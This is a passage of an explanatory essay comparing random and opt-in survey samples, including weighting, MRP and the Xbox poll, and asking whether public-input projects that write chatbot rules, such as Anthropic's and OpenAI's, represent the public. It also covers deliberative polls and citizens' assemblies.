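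Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April 2021 the Facebook survey estimated the national vaccination rate no more accurately than a random sample of fewer than ten people would have. The CDC's count also had faults, so *Unrepresentative big surveys (2021)*, a plain-language summary of the work, gives each survey's error as a range, 14 to 20 percentage points for the Facebook survey and 11 to 17 for the Census Bureau's.

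Weighting explains part of the error. The Facebook survey did not weight by education, and it underrepresented people without a college degree by nearly 20 points. But the Census Bureau's survey did weight by education and race, and it still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points. Bradley and colleagues took one round of the Axios-Ipsos survey from March and reweighted it using only age and gender, as the Facebook survey had. The reweighted survey overestimated vaccination by 2 points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey in the same period. Careful recruitment seems to have improved accuracy more than weighting did.

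However, both big surveys invited people at random rather than using an opt-in panel, and nearly everyone ignored the invitation. The study is excellent evidence that a large sample does not remove selection bias, but only indirect evidence about a quota sample of 1,000 volunteers. Small size did not guarantee accuracy either. Bradley and colleagues looked at three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them also missed the benchmark.

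The researchers who ran the Facebook survey accepted that it overestimated vaccination but thought the criticism unfair. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) explained that they had designed it to detect changes over time and differences between places, which a steady bias does little to distort. When they tested how well it ranked the states by vaccination rate, they found that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to do as well in late March, when the states were hard to tell apart. They also objected that the calculation of ρ combines selection bias with false answers, since a respondent who lies about being vaccinated adds to the same error. Bradley and colleagues, however, found that the survey had exaggerated the pace of vaccination as well as its level.

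The dispute matters for rules about chatbots because the organisers of a public-input process often need a ranking of proposals more than percentages. If volunteers overstate support for every proposal by about the same amount, the ranking will still be right. But the organisers could not tell which proposals had majority support, and they would need a reason to think the bias was similar across proposals.

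### When most people ignore the invitation

The mathematics of random sampling assumes that everyone selected takes part. Brick (2014), a statistician who co-chaired a later AAPOR task force, asked whether a survey with poor coverage and high nonresponse is still a probability sample. According to a presentation from AAPOR (2023), the response to many such surveys is so low that "they basically are non-probability samples". It reported that the response rate for Pew's typical telephone surveys fell from 36% in 1997 to 9% in 2012.

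Response rates for probability-based panels can be lower still, because people drop out at every stage. If one invited person in ten joins a panel, and one member in five answers a particular survey, only 2% of those first invited have answered it. In MacInnis and Krosnick's study, the online random sample had a cumulative rate of 2.0%, and the telephone sample had a rate of 15.3%. Later figures look higher but often cover only one stage. *The Relationship between US Adults’ Misconceptions about COVID-19 Vaccines and Vaccination Preferences* (2021) reports that 1,027 of 4,526 invited members of a panel run by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, completed a survey, or 22.7%. That rate leaves out everyone who had declined to join the panel. The 32% that Mercer reported for Pew's address-based survey in 2024 is for a single survey that did not require people to join a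 panel.

Bradley and colleagues defend random selection mathematically. When invitations go out at random, only the people invited can choose whether to take part. That might be about 2,000 people for Axios-Ipsos, compared with 255 million adults for a survey open to anyone. By Meng's formula, a given correlation between whether people respond and what they answer produces a much smaller error in the smaller group.

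But the correlation may not be the same in both groups. If people on the yes side of the evenly split question are 26% more likely to answer a random letter, the survey will find 55.8% in favour, as the volunteer sample did. The error depends only on how much more likely one side is to take part, not on whether the 1,000 respondents come from 5,000 letters or from the whole country. Random invitation helps if that imbalance is smaller when people are invited by letter than when they come forward unprompted.

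Self-selection probably biases randomly recruited panels less than it biases opt-in samples. Many people ignore a letter because they are busy or away, and a general invitation to join a panel gives them little reason to reply because of their views on AI. Researchers can also try to include people who would otherwise not take part. Pew lets people answer by telephone because some groups dislike taking surveys online, and Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had none at home. In one round of the Axios-Ipsos survey, these offline members made up 1% of respondents, but leaving them out raised the estimated vaccination rate by half a percentage point.

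The best reply is still the track record of random samples. In MacInnis and Krosnick's study, they were the most accurate despite response rates of 15.3% and 2.0%, which had dropped considerably since a similar comparison in 2004. That fieldwork is now 14 years old, but Kennedy's lecture reported the same pattern from 2021, when Pew put 27 benchmark questions to three opt-in panels and three panels recruited from random addresses. Low response rates evidently do not make the two kinds of sample equivalent, even if they weaken the theory behind random sampling more than the textbooks suggest.

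Random panels also have a surplus of politically and civically engaged people, who may well differ from others on how a chatbot should discuss an election. Pew weights for this, and in the 2021 comparison it adjusted every sample on 12 variables, including volunteering, voter registration, religion and party. But this relies on the same assumption as weighting an opt-in sample.

Defenders of random selection can argue that their samples need less correction. The design effect measures how much weighting inflates the random error in a survey result, with 1 meaning no inflation. It was 1.1 to 1.2 for Axios-Ipsos and 4.4 to 4.8 for the Census Bureau's survey. Bradley and colleagues took this as a sign that Axios-Ipsos was accurate because of how it collected its data. But Kennedy acknowledges that some probability-based polls in recent elections were far off because the pollsters had weighted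 them badly.

### What random recruitment costs

Kennedy says that Pew's surveys cost more than opt-in ones because persuading randomly chosen people to take part takes time and labour. She doesn't give the total cost of a survey, but she says Pew pays its panel members an average of $11 per survey. She uses a $1 reward as an example when explaining how fraudsters make money from opt-in surveys. At those rates, rewards for 1,000 people would cost $11,000 on a random panel and $1,000 on an opt-in one. Pew must also pay for letters, reminders, telephone interviewers and equipment for people who are offline.

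Whether the extra money is well spent depends on the claim the organisers want to make. If 1,000 volunteers give only as much accuracy as 74 random respondents on some question, the organisers could pay 13 times as much for each random respondent and still get the same accuracy for their money. Real random panels also have selection bias, so the break-even price would be lower in practice. And 74 people would be far too few to compare age groups or collect unusual ideas.

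The organisers do not have to build their own panel. According to AAPOR's *Data Quality Metrics for Online Samples*, probability-based online panels have become increasingly common since 2016, and several sell space to outside clients. Rewards of $11,000 are a small expense for a company that spends billions of dollars on training models, but they could be an obstacle for a small nonprofit, particularly one that wants each person to spend an hour talking to a chatbot or voting on statements.

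### Random selection across many countries

People all over the world use the same AI models, but no list of the world's adults exists, so a global random sample has to combine national ones. Some countries keep population registers that researchers can draw names from. Where there is no usable list, survey teams randomly choose small areas, then households within each area, then one adult in each household, and send an interviewer.

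Survey organisations already use random sampling on a large scale. For its World Poll, Gallup interviews about 1,000 people in each of more than 140 countries in a typical year, by telephone where most people have one and face to face in many other places. The poll leaves out areas too dangerous or remote for interviewers. Afrobarometer conducts face-to-face surveys with random samples in more than 30 African countries. The European Social Survey requires random selection at every stage and forbids both quotas and the replacement of people who refuse. In the 2019 World Risk Poll, carried out for the British charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, Gallup asked about 150,000 people in 142 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country.

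Random selection is feasible across most of the world for a short question that an interviewer can read aloud. The tasks in public-input projects are harder to carry out in door-to-door interviews. OpenAI's participants had to compare four chatbot responses to each question, in English. Doing the same with a random sample in rural India or Kenya would require translating every response and reading them aloud to people who can't read.

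Sample size is another difficulty. OpenAI's project averaged only about 37 participants per country outside the United States. Even a perfect random sample of 37 people has a margin of error of 16 points. OpenAI would have needed about 19,000 participants to describe each of its 19 countries separately with a margin of about 3 points.

Designed surveys may also be less accurate elsewhere than the American results suggest. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys in India with the government's vaccination records for mid-2021. The Indian arm of the Facebook survey, with a median of 25,000 responses, overestimated first doses by 37 points on average. A survey by the polling firm CVoter, with a median of 2,700 responses, was closer but still 14 points too high. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (2025) found that 34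 surveys missed the vaccination rate among people aged 18 to 59 by a median of 9.8 points. Most of the surveys with a clear error overestimated the rate.

Anyone making claims about the world's public also has to decide how much each country should count, and random selection doesn't determine this. If every national sample has 1,000 people and every answer counts equally, Iceland has as much influence on the rules as India. If the organisers weight answers by population instead, India and China together account for more than a third of the result.

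## The view that well-adjusted volunteer samples are good enough

Doug Rivers, who took his name off AAPOR's 2010 report, co-founded Knowledge Networks in 1998, which invited randomly selected people to join its online panel. He now works for YouGov, whose panel members sign themselves up. In a 2016 article for YouGov, Rivers wrote that refusals and dropouts at Knowledge Networks had "destroyed any claim to being a true probability sample". He thinks it is better to select and weight panel members to resemble the population on many characteristics, including political ones.

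Many who defend this view have a commercial interest in it. Rivers's employer sells surveys of volunteers, and so does Verasight, whose staff have written some of the recent papers on the subject. The statistician Andrew Gelman of Columbia University, the best-known academic on this side, has worked with YouGov on several projects. He wrote in 2014 that the company was not paying him but might in future.

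### The argument from low response rates

In July 2014 *The New York Times* and CBS News began using YouGov's panels for election coverage (*Change Is Afoot in the World of Election Polling*, Amstat News). Michael Link, then president of AAPOR, objected that such methods had "little grounding in theory". Gelman (2014), in *President of American Association of Buggy-Whip Manufacturers takes a strong stand*, replied that about 90% of the people invited to a traditional survey were not answering, and that the theory of random sampling doesn't cover them, so pollsters have to make assumptions about them. He argued that the same kind of assumptions would support conclusions about people an internet survey never reached.

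Response rates have fallen further since then. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, put them at 1.6% to 3.4% for the most rigorous random samples in the United States. Both authors work for Verasight, which also conducts random surveys. They add that a high response rate doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The American National Election Study, an academic survey, had a response rate of 36.7% in 2020, but Donald Trump's supporters were less likely to take part. According to Morris (2026), in *All polls are models now*, the study's weighted results showed Joe Biden 11.2 points ahead before an election he won by 4.5. Morris discloses that Verasight conducts his polls.

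Morris also reports an analysis by Verasight staff of polls before the 2024 presidential election. Random samples missed the margin between the candidates by 3.3 points on average, and volunteer samples missed it by 4.1. But volunteer samples from firms that met certain transparency standards missed by only 2.3 points. These are good results for volunteer samples, but election pollsters have an advantage over the organisers of an AI project because they can adjust for how people voted last time, which is a strong guide to how they will vote next.

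Gelman's argument doesn't show that assumptions about the people missing from a sample are as safe for volunteer samples as for random ones. Enns and Marshall accept that researchers can't assume a volunteer sample matches the population on unmeasured characteristics, though they say the same of random samples with low response rates. Whether volunteer samples are good enough therefore depends heavily on how well adjustment works.

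### Weighting and the assumption behind it

Suppose a project asks 1,000 volunteers whether chatbots should decline medical questions. Graduates make up 60% of the sample but only 35% of adults. In the sample, 70% of graduates and 50% of other people say yes. The raw result is

0.60 × 70% + 0.40 × 50% = 62%

To correct the balance, the researchers count each graduate as 0.58 of a person (35 ÷ 60) and everyone else as 1.63 (65 ÷ 40). The weighted result is

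0.35 × 70% + 0.65 × 50% = 57%

A quota of 350 graduates would have given the same 57%, as long as the additional non-graduates answered like those already in the sample.

Now suppose that the volunteers in both groups are 8 points keener on the rule than their peers. Among all adults, support is then 62% for graduates and 42% for everyone else, and the true figure is

0.35 × 62% + 0.65 × 42% = 49%

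Weighting has removed 5 of the 13 points of error, but the survey still shows a comfortable majority for a rule that fewer than half of adults support. The researchers could not detect the remaining error from their data.

The 8-point gap breaks the assumption behind all weighting, that participants and non-participants in the same group answer alike on average. In symbols,

E(Y | X, R = 1) = E(Y | X, R = 0)

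where Y is the answer, X is the set of characteristics used for adjustment, and R is 1 for people who took part and 0 for everyone else. Survey researchers call nonresponse "ignorable" when this condition holds. Trussler, in *Advanced Topics in Weighting*, gives the example of voter turnout, which surveys overestimate partly because enthusiastic people are more likely both to vote and to answer surveys. His course notes put the difficulty in one line: "We cannot weight to enthusiasm."

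Weighting can even increase the error. Enns and Marshall point out that it gives extra influence to the members of an underrepresented group who did respond, and they may not be typical of that group. In the example, suppose non-graduates as a whole support the rule at 70%, as graduates do, but the non-graduates who join panels support it less. True support is then 70%, so the raw figure of 62% is 8 points too low and the weighted figure of 57% is 13 points too low.

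Real surveys adjust for several characteristics at once, most often by raking. The researcher adjusts the weights until the sample has the right share of men and women, then adjusts them again for education. The second adjustment usually changes the share of men and women, so the researcher repeats the steps until every characteristic matches its target. The researcher needs only the population totals for each characteristic, not for combinations such as people of a certain age with a certain education.

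Rivers sees a serious weakness in weighting by each characteristic separately when a sample is badly unbalanced. Members of ethnic minorities who answer surveys tend to be well educated, so a sample can match the country on race and on education separately and still contain too few minority members with little education. Simple quotas have the same fault. Rivers recommends weighting by combinations of characteristics instead.

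### Matching and multilevel regression

Matching is another way to account for combinations of characteristics. The researcher draws a target sample of, say, 1,500 people from high-quality data such as a large government survey. For each person in the target, a computer finds the most similar volunteer it has not already used. When everyone in the target has a match, the researcher discards the remaining volunteers. If the target includes a woman who drives a bus in Ohio and has no degree or party affiliation, the computer looks for a volunteer like her. If the pool of volunteers is small, the closest match may have little in common with her.

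Propensity weighting keeps all the volunteers. A statistical model compares them with the population data to estimate whether people like each volunteer are over- or under-represented, and by how much. Volunteers from under-represented groups get larger weights.

Gelman prefers multilevel regression with poststratification, usually shortened to MRP. The researcher divides the population into cells, each a combination of characteristics, such as white women aged 18 to 29 with a degree who live in Texas. The estimate for the whole population is the average of the cell estimates, weighted by size:

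estimate = Σ (N × y) ÷ Σ N

Here N is the number of people in a cell and y is the estimated support among them. This step is called poststratification, and the example with graduates applied it to two cells.

Many of the thousands of cells contain one volunteer or none, so the researcher can't just average the answers in each. Multilevel regression instead predicts support from the characteristics that define the cell. It estimates a separate effect for each age group, each state and so on, and pulls the effects that rest on little data towards the average. The estimate for older Black women in Ohio draws on the answers of other older people, women, Black respondents and Ohioans. It can be accurate even if nobody in the sample has all four characteristics, provided the model describes well how they combine.

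The best-known test of the method used a poll on the Xbox, Microsoft's games console. In *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues analysed answers from the last 45 days of the 2012 presidential campaign between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney. Xbox users could say once a day whom they would vote for. The first time they took part, they also gave their sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. The poll collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of voters, and people under 30 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of voters.

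The raw answers suggested a landslide for Romney, but Obama won about 52% of the votes cast for the two main candidates. Wang and colleagues used all eight characteristics to divide voters into 176,256 cells, and took the size of each cell from exit polls of 101,638 voters in 2008. Their adjusted estimate for the day before the election was off by 0.6 percentage points. Across the 50 states and the District of Columbia, the average error was 2.5 points. For women aged 65 and over, who are unlikely to use an Xbox, the estimate was within a point of the 2012 exit poll.

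In *High-Frequency Polling with Non-Representative Data*, Gelman, Goel and colleagues also tried raking on the same answers. Raking removed much of the error but seemed to overstate Obama's support consistently. The MRP estimates were already stable once the model included sex, age, state, race and party.

The result is impressive, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Party and past vote predict a person's next vote very well, so within a cell there was little room for Xbox users to differ from other voters. Exit polls supplied the population figures. The sample was also so large that the 7% of interviews with women came to more than 50,000. A project with 1,000 participants and the same imbalance would include only about 70 women. The researchers also did the analysis after the election, as *Forecasting Elections with Dirty Data* (Goel, 2013) acknowledges, though they used only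 population data available beforehand.

### How much adjustment helps on other questions

Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) ran a broader test for Pew in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*. They bought more than 30,000 interviews from three opt-in vendors in 2016 and compared the answers with 24 benchmarks from high-quality surveys, mostly on behaviour and circumstances. They applied raking, matching and propensity weighting, alone and in combination, first using only demographics (age, sex, race and ethnicity, education and region), then adding party, ideology, voter registration and whether the person was an evangelical Christian.

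The average error was 8.4 points without weighting and about 7.6 after weighting on demographics. Adding the political variables reduced it to 6 points at best, only about 30% below the unweighted error. The choice of method hardly mattered, since the elaborate methods never beat raking by more than 0.3 points. Sample size hardly mattered either, since raking with all nine variables left an average error of 6.3 points with both 2,000 and 8,000 interviews. With 2,000 interviews, matching alone was a full point worse than raking, and it did better only from about 3,500 interviews, so it is not a promising way to repair a finished sample of 1,000.

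The benefit of weighting depended heavily on the topic. On political engagement, weighting by demographics reduced the average error from 22.3 points to 19.4, and weighting with the political variables reduced it to 10.6. On personal finances, weighting made the results worse. The volunteers were poorer than the public but better educated, so giving more weight to people with less education made the sample poorer still.

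Mercer and colleagues also looked at opinions, for which they had no benchmarks. Adding the political variables lowered support for the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health reform, from 51% to 46%, but the share who wanted government to do more to solve problems fell only from 56% to 55%. Political weighting evidently matters most for questions on which the parties are far apart.

Pew's study did not test multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP). In *The most important aspect of a statistical analysis* (2018), Gelman agreed with most of the study but argued that complex methods are valuable because they let researchers adjust for more variables. That is compatible with Pew's result, which shows only that complex methods add little when the variables are the same.

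Goel, a co-author of the Xbox study, worked with Obeng and Rothschild on a test that is closer to what AI projects do, because it was about opinions. In that test, described in *Online, Opt-in Surveys*, about 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, answered 49 questions on matters such as abortion and taxes. The researchers compared the answers with those from random samples surveyed by Pew and by the General Social Survey, a long-running academic study. The median gap was 9.1 points before adjustment, 8.7 after raking and 7.4 after a model-based adjustment similar to MRP. On 12 questions included in both random-sample surveys, the results of those two surveys differed by a median of 8.6 points.

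This is probably the best evidence that adjusted volunteer samples can measure opinions about as well as random samples, but it has two weaknesses. The surveys differed in wording, date and manner of interview, so some of each gap is unrelated to who took part. The model-based adjustment also used party, ideology and past vote, while the raking used only demographics, so the model-based adjustment's advantage may come from the extra variables, as Pew's results suggest.

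### Verasight's replication of Pew's benchmark study

Pew's 2023 study found larger errors in opt-in samples than in random ones. Enns and Marshall object that two of its three opt-in samples came from marketplaces or blends of suppliers, and that all three relied on simple quotas. They argue that we can infer little about better opt-in samples from these.

Verasight had already tried to show this. Enns, Goranson and colleagues (2023), in *We Replicated Pew Research Center's Recent Benchmarking Study*, put 25 of Pew's 28 benchmark questions to 4,047 members of Verasight's panel. They weighted the answers on 10 variables, including income, party, smoking and type of home, and left those variables out of the comparison. The panel's mean and median errors were lower than those of all three of Pew's opt-in samples, and its estimates differed from those of Pew's random samples by about 1.5 points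 on average.

Verasight was comparing its own product with its competitors', so the results deserve some caution. It also recruits part of its panel by writing to random addresses and texting random people, so the study is not a clean test of volunteer samples. Enns and colleagues report that Verasight beat at least one of the three random samples on more than half of the answers, but if all four samples were equally accurate, any one of them would do that about 75% of the time.

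The replication suggests that opt-in samples vary in quality and that buyers can get better ones than those Pew tested. A better sample need not cost much more. In 2023 a 50-question Verasight survey cost academics and nonprofits about $5,000, while NORC charged at least $3,000 to put three questions to its random panel.

### Which variables matter for views on AI

A variable is worth adjusting for if it is related to people's answers and the sample differs from the population on it. For rules about chatbots, such variables plausibly include how much people use AI, how far they trust technology, and their politics. Someone who consults a chatbot every day may well want fewer refusals than someone who has never tried one, even if both are 40-year-old graduates from Ohio.

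Reliable population figures exist for politics. Pew Research Center's *National Public Opinion Reference Survey (NPORS)* describes a yearly survey that Pew runs partly to provide them. Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey Methodology* (2026) reports that the 2026 round reached 5,511 adults through random addresses and that nearly half of them answered on paper. Pollsters still have to decide how to use the figures. Morris found that different but defensible ways of weighting by party moved the Democrats' lead in his polls from 7.1 points to 9.2.

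Figures on AI go out of date quickly. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that the share of US adults who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 33% in mid-2023 and 48% in February 2026, when the question's wording also changed. Rivers warns against weighting to old figures for anything that can change, because this hides the change. An opt-in sample can't supply the population figures needed to weight it. Goel and colleagues doubt that any statistical method could make an online volunteer poll measure internet use in the whole population, and measuring AI use presents much the same difficulty.

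Organisers can't even assume that volunteers are keener on technology than other people. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Surveys* (Sostek, 2019) repeated most of Pew's 2018 benchmark questions on Google's survey platform, which found its respondents mainly on news sites. Google's respondents included too few people who used social networks or sent text messages, whereas Pew's opt-in samples had contained too many users of tablets and social networks.

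Trust in technology is even harder to adjust for. No census measures it, so the population figure would have to come from another survey, which people who distrust technology may also avoid. Trust in AI would probably be the most useful variable, since it is closest to what the project is meant to find out. For the same reason, a reliable population figure for it is almost as hard to get as the answer itself.

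The AI projects matched their samples on much simpler characteristics:

| Project | Demographics | Politics | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Age, gender, income, geography | No | No target; excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI |
| Democratic fine-tuning | Age, sex | Political affiliation | No |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | None reported | None reported | None reported |
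| Anthropic Public Record | Age, gender, education, race and ethnicity, state | No | No |

Only democratic fine-tuning matched its sample on politics. Judging by Pew's evidence, this probably helped more with its questions about abortion and the January 6th riot than with its question about homework. Collective Constitutional AI did not match on education or race, though chatbot use varies by race. In Verasight's *2025 August AI Survey* (2025), the share of people who had asked a chatbot a question ranged from 55% of white respondents to 73% of those in the "other" category, with Hispanic respondents at 63%.

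The defence of volunteer samples by Rivers, Gelman and Verasight applies to samples adjusted with rich data on the characteristics that matter, so it gives these projects only limited support. Collective Constitutional AI recruited through a marketplace and relied on simple quotas, both of which Enns and Marshall criticise in Pew's opt-in samples. The Public Record used YouGov's panel, but Anthropic's list of the characteristics used for quotas and weights omits the political ones that Rivers recommends.

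When organisers have no population target for a variable, Morris suggests adding it to the weights anyway and seeing how far the results move. When he did this with ideology in a poll of Wisconsin's 2026 Democratic primary for governor, the leading candidate's margin changed by about 11 points, even though Morris had already adjusted for demographics and party. An AI project could ask participants how often they use chatbots, weight the results as if daily users were 20% of the public and then 50%, and check whether the same principles are selected. But Collective Constitutional AI had at most about 139 votes per statement, so dividing the voters into three levels of use would leave fewer than 50 in an average group. Weighting also could not account for people unfamiliar with generative AI, because the project had excluded them.

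## The view that public input need not mirror the population

Rivers and Krosnick disagree about how to make a sample resemble the public, but both assume that it should. Some people who run or support public-input projects reject that assumption. In a 2026 post, the Collective Intelligence Project described a survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries as a structured dialogue, "not a nationally representative opinion poll". On this view, the people who help write a chatbot's rules need not match the census any more than speakers at a town meeting do. Supporters give several unrelated reasons for this view, some much better than others.

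### Finding ideas the developer missed

A software company can act on a bug report without knowing whether the sender is a typical user, because one report of a real bug is enough. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, have made a similar case for public input. *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023) reports that Huang said at an OpenAI event that the public has specific worries which should count, while experts know what is feasible to test. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, argues that the Anthropic project proved that public input can make a model better as well as more legitimate, because the model trained on the public's principles gave less biased answers in some areas. Huang and colleagues found a comparatively large drop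 in bias about disability, which they think the public's emphasis on accessibility may explain.

A project that is looking for ideas can tolerate a badly unbalanced sample. Suppose one adult in 200 has had an experience that would lead them to propose a particular rule. The chance of recruiting at least one such person is

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is their share of the pool from which the project recruits and n is the number of participants. For a random sample of 1,000, the chance is over 99%. If such people are only a fifth as common among panel members as among adults in general, it is still 63%, and recruiting 2,000 volunteers raises it to 86%. More volunteers do help here, whereas they do nothing to reduce selection bias in a percentage. But if nobody on the panel has had the experience, the chance is zero at any sample size, and the organisers would do better to recruit somewhere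 else as well.

The comparison with bug reports fails when someone has to decide which ideas are good. An engineer can check a bug report by reproducing the bug, but no similar test can show whether a chatbot should volunteer moral advice. If the developer's staff decide, a few employees still choose the rules, though from a longer list of ideas. If the participants vote, the result again depends on who they are.

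Anthropic's project relied on votes. A statement needed a group-aware consensus score of about 0.723 to be included. The software had found two opinion groups, so a statement could reach that score with, for example, 85% agreement in both. The accessibility principle passed because large majorities in both groups supported it once somebody had suggested it. A rule that mattered a great deal to a small religious minority but seemed pointless to everyone else would have failed. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for how much each principle mattered to people.

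OpenAI's 2025 project is easier to defend as a search for ideas. OpenAI reported that participants' rankings departed from the Model Spec mainly on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The people who write the rules can use that list to choose which passages to review, even if every percentage behind it is somewhat wrong. To decide how to change those passages, they also need a reason to think that the participants are right or that many other people agree with them.

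A good idea from a volunteer does not entitle anyone to write that "the public wants" it. Organisers tend to forget this. The Collective Intelligence Project said in one post that it was not reporting a representative poll, but the same post reports, as a poll would, that 36.6% of "people" think AI could make better decisions for them than the politicians they elect.

### Considered judgment instead of first reactions

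James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, objects to ordinary polls because most people have given little thought to the questions. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* attributes this to "rational ignorance", meaning that one citizen's opinion hardly affects policy, so she has little reason to study the issues. In Fishkin's method, the deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample and then invite members of the sample to discuss the issue. Fishkin (2018) explains that an advisory committee whose members disagree with one another sets the agenda and prepares balanced briefing material, and participants question competing experts. The organisers then compare opinions before and after the discussion.

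The objection applies especially to rules for AI, since few people have considered how a chatbot should answer a user who hints at suicide. But it also counts against most of the AI projects. OpenAI acknowledges that its participants judged each behaviour in isolation, so someone could favour allowing erotica without considering children's safety. Huang and colleagues say that letting participants discuss the statements might have produced a more reflective result. Democratic fine-tuning came closest to meeting the objection because its chatbot interviewed people about their own decisions, but the interviews were short and the participants never talked to each other.

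AI companies have also paid for real deliberation. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should treat their users. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes a later event, which Meta ran with the Stanford lab and companies including Microsoft and PayPal. It involved 503 people in India and the United States, whom Meta calls a representative sample. In October 2025 the lab held *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's AI law. The lab compared the results with those of control groups to help show whether the discussion changed people's minds. Even perfect random samples of 202 and 52 people would have margins of error of about 7 and 14 percentage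 points.

Deliberative democrats want random selection as well as reflection. Fishkin wants a random sample because it is a "microcosm of society". DemocracyNext, a nonprofit that promotes citizens' assemblies, wants members chosen by lottery, and *Reimagining Democracy for AI* specifies that everyone should have a roughly equal chance of selection. This makes sense because a deliberative poll is meant to show what the public would think if it had the time and information, and discussion does not make a group of volunteers representative of the public.

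Suppose 60% of a group of volunteers favour a rule before discussing it and 50% favour it afterwards, while 45% of all adults favour it today. If discussion would lower support among all adults by the same 10 points, 35% of the informed public would favour the rule, well below the volunteers' final figure. The 10-point fall could still be informative, because it would match the fall among all adults whenever volunteers are as persuadable as other people, even if their initial views differ.

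### Selection by lot

Citizens' assemblies, which usually meet over several weekends and write recommendations, tend to use two lotteries. Organisers first send invitations to thousands of randomly chosen addresses. People willing to take part reply with details such as their age and education, and a second lottery picks members from these volunteers so that the assembly matches the population on those characteristics. In 2019 the organisers of Climate Assembly UK wrote to 30,000 addresses to fill 110 places, and volunteers came from fewer than one in ten of them.

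Those who accept such an invitation have therefore selected themselves, and the second lottery, like a quota, can correct only for characteristics the organisers ask about. The self-selection may even be worse than in a survey, because taking part means giving up several weekends. People who distrust the organisers or dislike arguing with strangers also have good reason to decline. So deliberative democrats can hardly dismiss opt-in panels because their members chose to take part.

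The lottery still has two advantages. The bus driver in Ohio might get a letter even if she would never look for a discussion about AI, and a campaign group can't fill the room with its supporters. Fishkin stresses the second advantage in McKinsey's *What the people think when they're really thinking*, where he writes that a deliberative poll represents the whole population and not just the more intense groups.

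Some critics think the attention to lotteries is misplaced altogether. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on random selection and deliberation, and should instead study lasting democratic publics and how they shape behaviour. An assembly that disbands after its final weekend cannot easily check what a company did with its recommendations.

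### Fair procedures and people outside them

Reasonable people disagree about morality, and no argument is likely to persuade them all. Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at DeepMind, concludes from this in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that the task is to find principles for AI that people widely regard as fair, whether or not they are the true ones. He wants the process of choosing them to give no party an arbitrary advantage. He adds that a vote can give principles legitimacy because, unlike a good argument, it shows that people have actively endorsed them. Huang and colleagues cite him to support their own method, which gave every participant an equal ability to express views and vote.

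Elections are the best evidence for this position. Roughly a third of eligible Americans don't vote even in presidential elections, and voters are not a random sample of those eligible. Most people accept the winner anyway, because everyone eligible could have voted. A perfect sample also wouldn't guarantee good rules. Gabriel points out that most people in the past accepted practices that were seriously unjust, and an AI model that copied public opinion would copy its mistakes.

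An election is open to the whole electorate, and people know it is happening, but most Americans had no way to join Anthropic's project. It recruited participants through a survey marketplace and turned away anyone unfamiliar with generative AI. Giving the 1,002 participants equal votes did not give anyone else a say. Gabriel's own standard is a process that includes the reasoned opinions of everyone willing to cooperate, and many willing people never saw the invitation.

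By this standard, a lottery is fair even when chance produces an unrepresentative sample. If organisers draw 1,000 names from 260 million adults, each adult has the same chance of being picked, about one in 260,000. An open invitation can be fair too. Anthropic's interviews in December 2025 were a poor guide to the public, since only its own users could take part, but every user received an invitation. If the interviews had been about choosing rules for Claude's users, the company could have defended them as fair to that group without calling the participants representative.

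*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises a different worry about fairness, that the Anthropic process amounts to a kind of majority rule by its participants. Group-aware consensus partly answers this, because a statement scores badly if one opinion group rejects it, however large the other group is. But the software finds those groups among the people who voted, so it can't protect a group that didn't vote.

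Some defenders of participation care less about an equal chance for everyone than about hearing from the people a rule affects. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, follow the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a norm is legitimate only if everyone affected could agree to it in free and reasoned discussion. They want representatives of all affected groups to help write an AI constitution. Huang and colleagues make the practical point that people who suffer most from a harm are well placed to recognise it.

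This is a good reason for some samples not to mirror the population. A project on how chatbots should talk to suicidal users should recruit a far higher proportion of people who have been suicidal than the general public contains. Opt-in panels don't mirror the population either, but they over-represent people who like surveys or want the rewards, and there is no reason to expect these to be the people a given rule affects most.

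Somebody also has to decide who counts as affected. Beltoft and colleagues admit that whoever designs a participatory process makes such choices before any participant could have authorised them. They still see a point in the exercise, but they want designers to disclose who they are and whose mandate they have. They also propose marking some provisions of a constitution as contested and printing a minority version beside the main one. To qualify, a disagreement has to persist after informed discussion and belong to an identifiable group. Their proposal would make exact percentages less important, but organisers would need to know which groups disagreed. Anthropic's project did not break down its votes by demographic group.

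### The alternative of leaving it to employees

OpenAI began its 2025 announcement by saying that no single person or institution should define how an ideal AI behaves for everyone. The practical case for imperfect samples starts from the fact that a company's staff usually define this behavior when there is no public input. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* adds that companies are already releasing AI agents, so somebody is making these decisions with or without public input.

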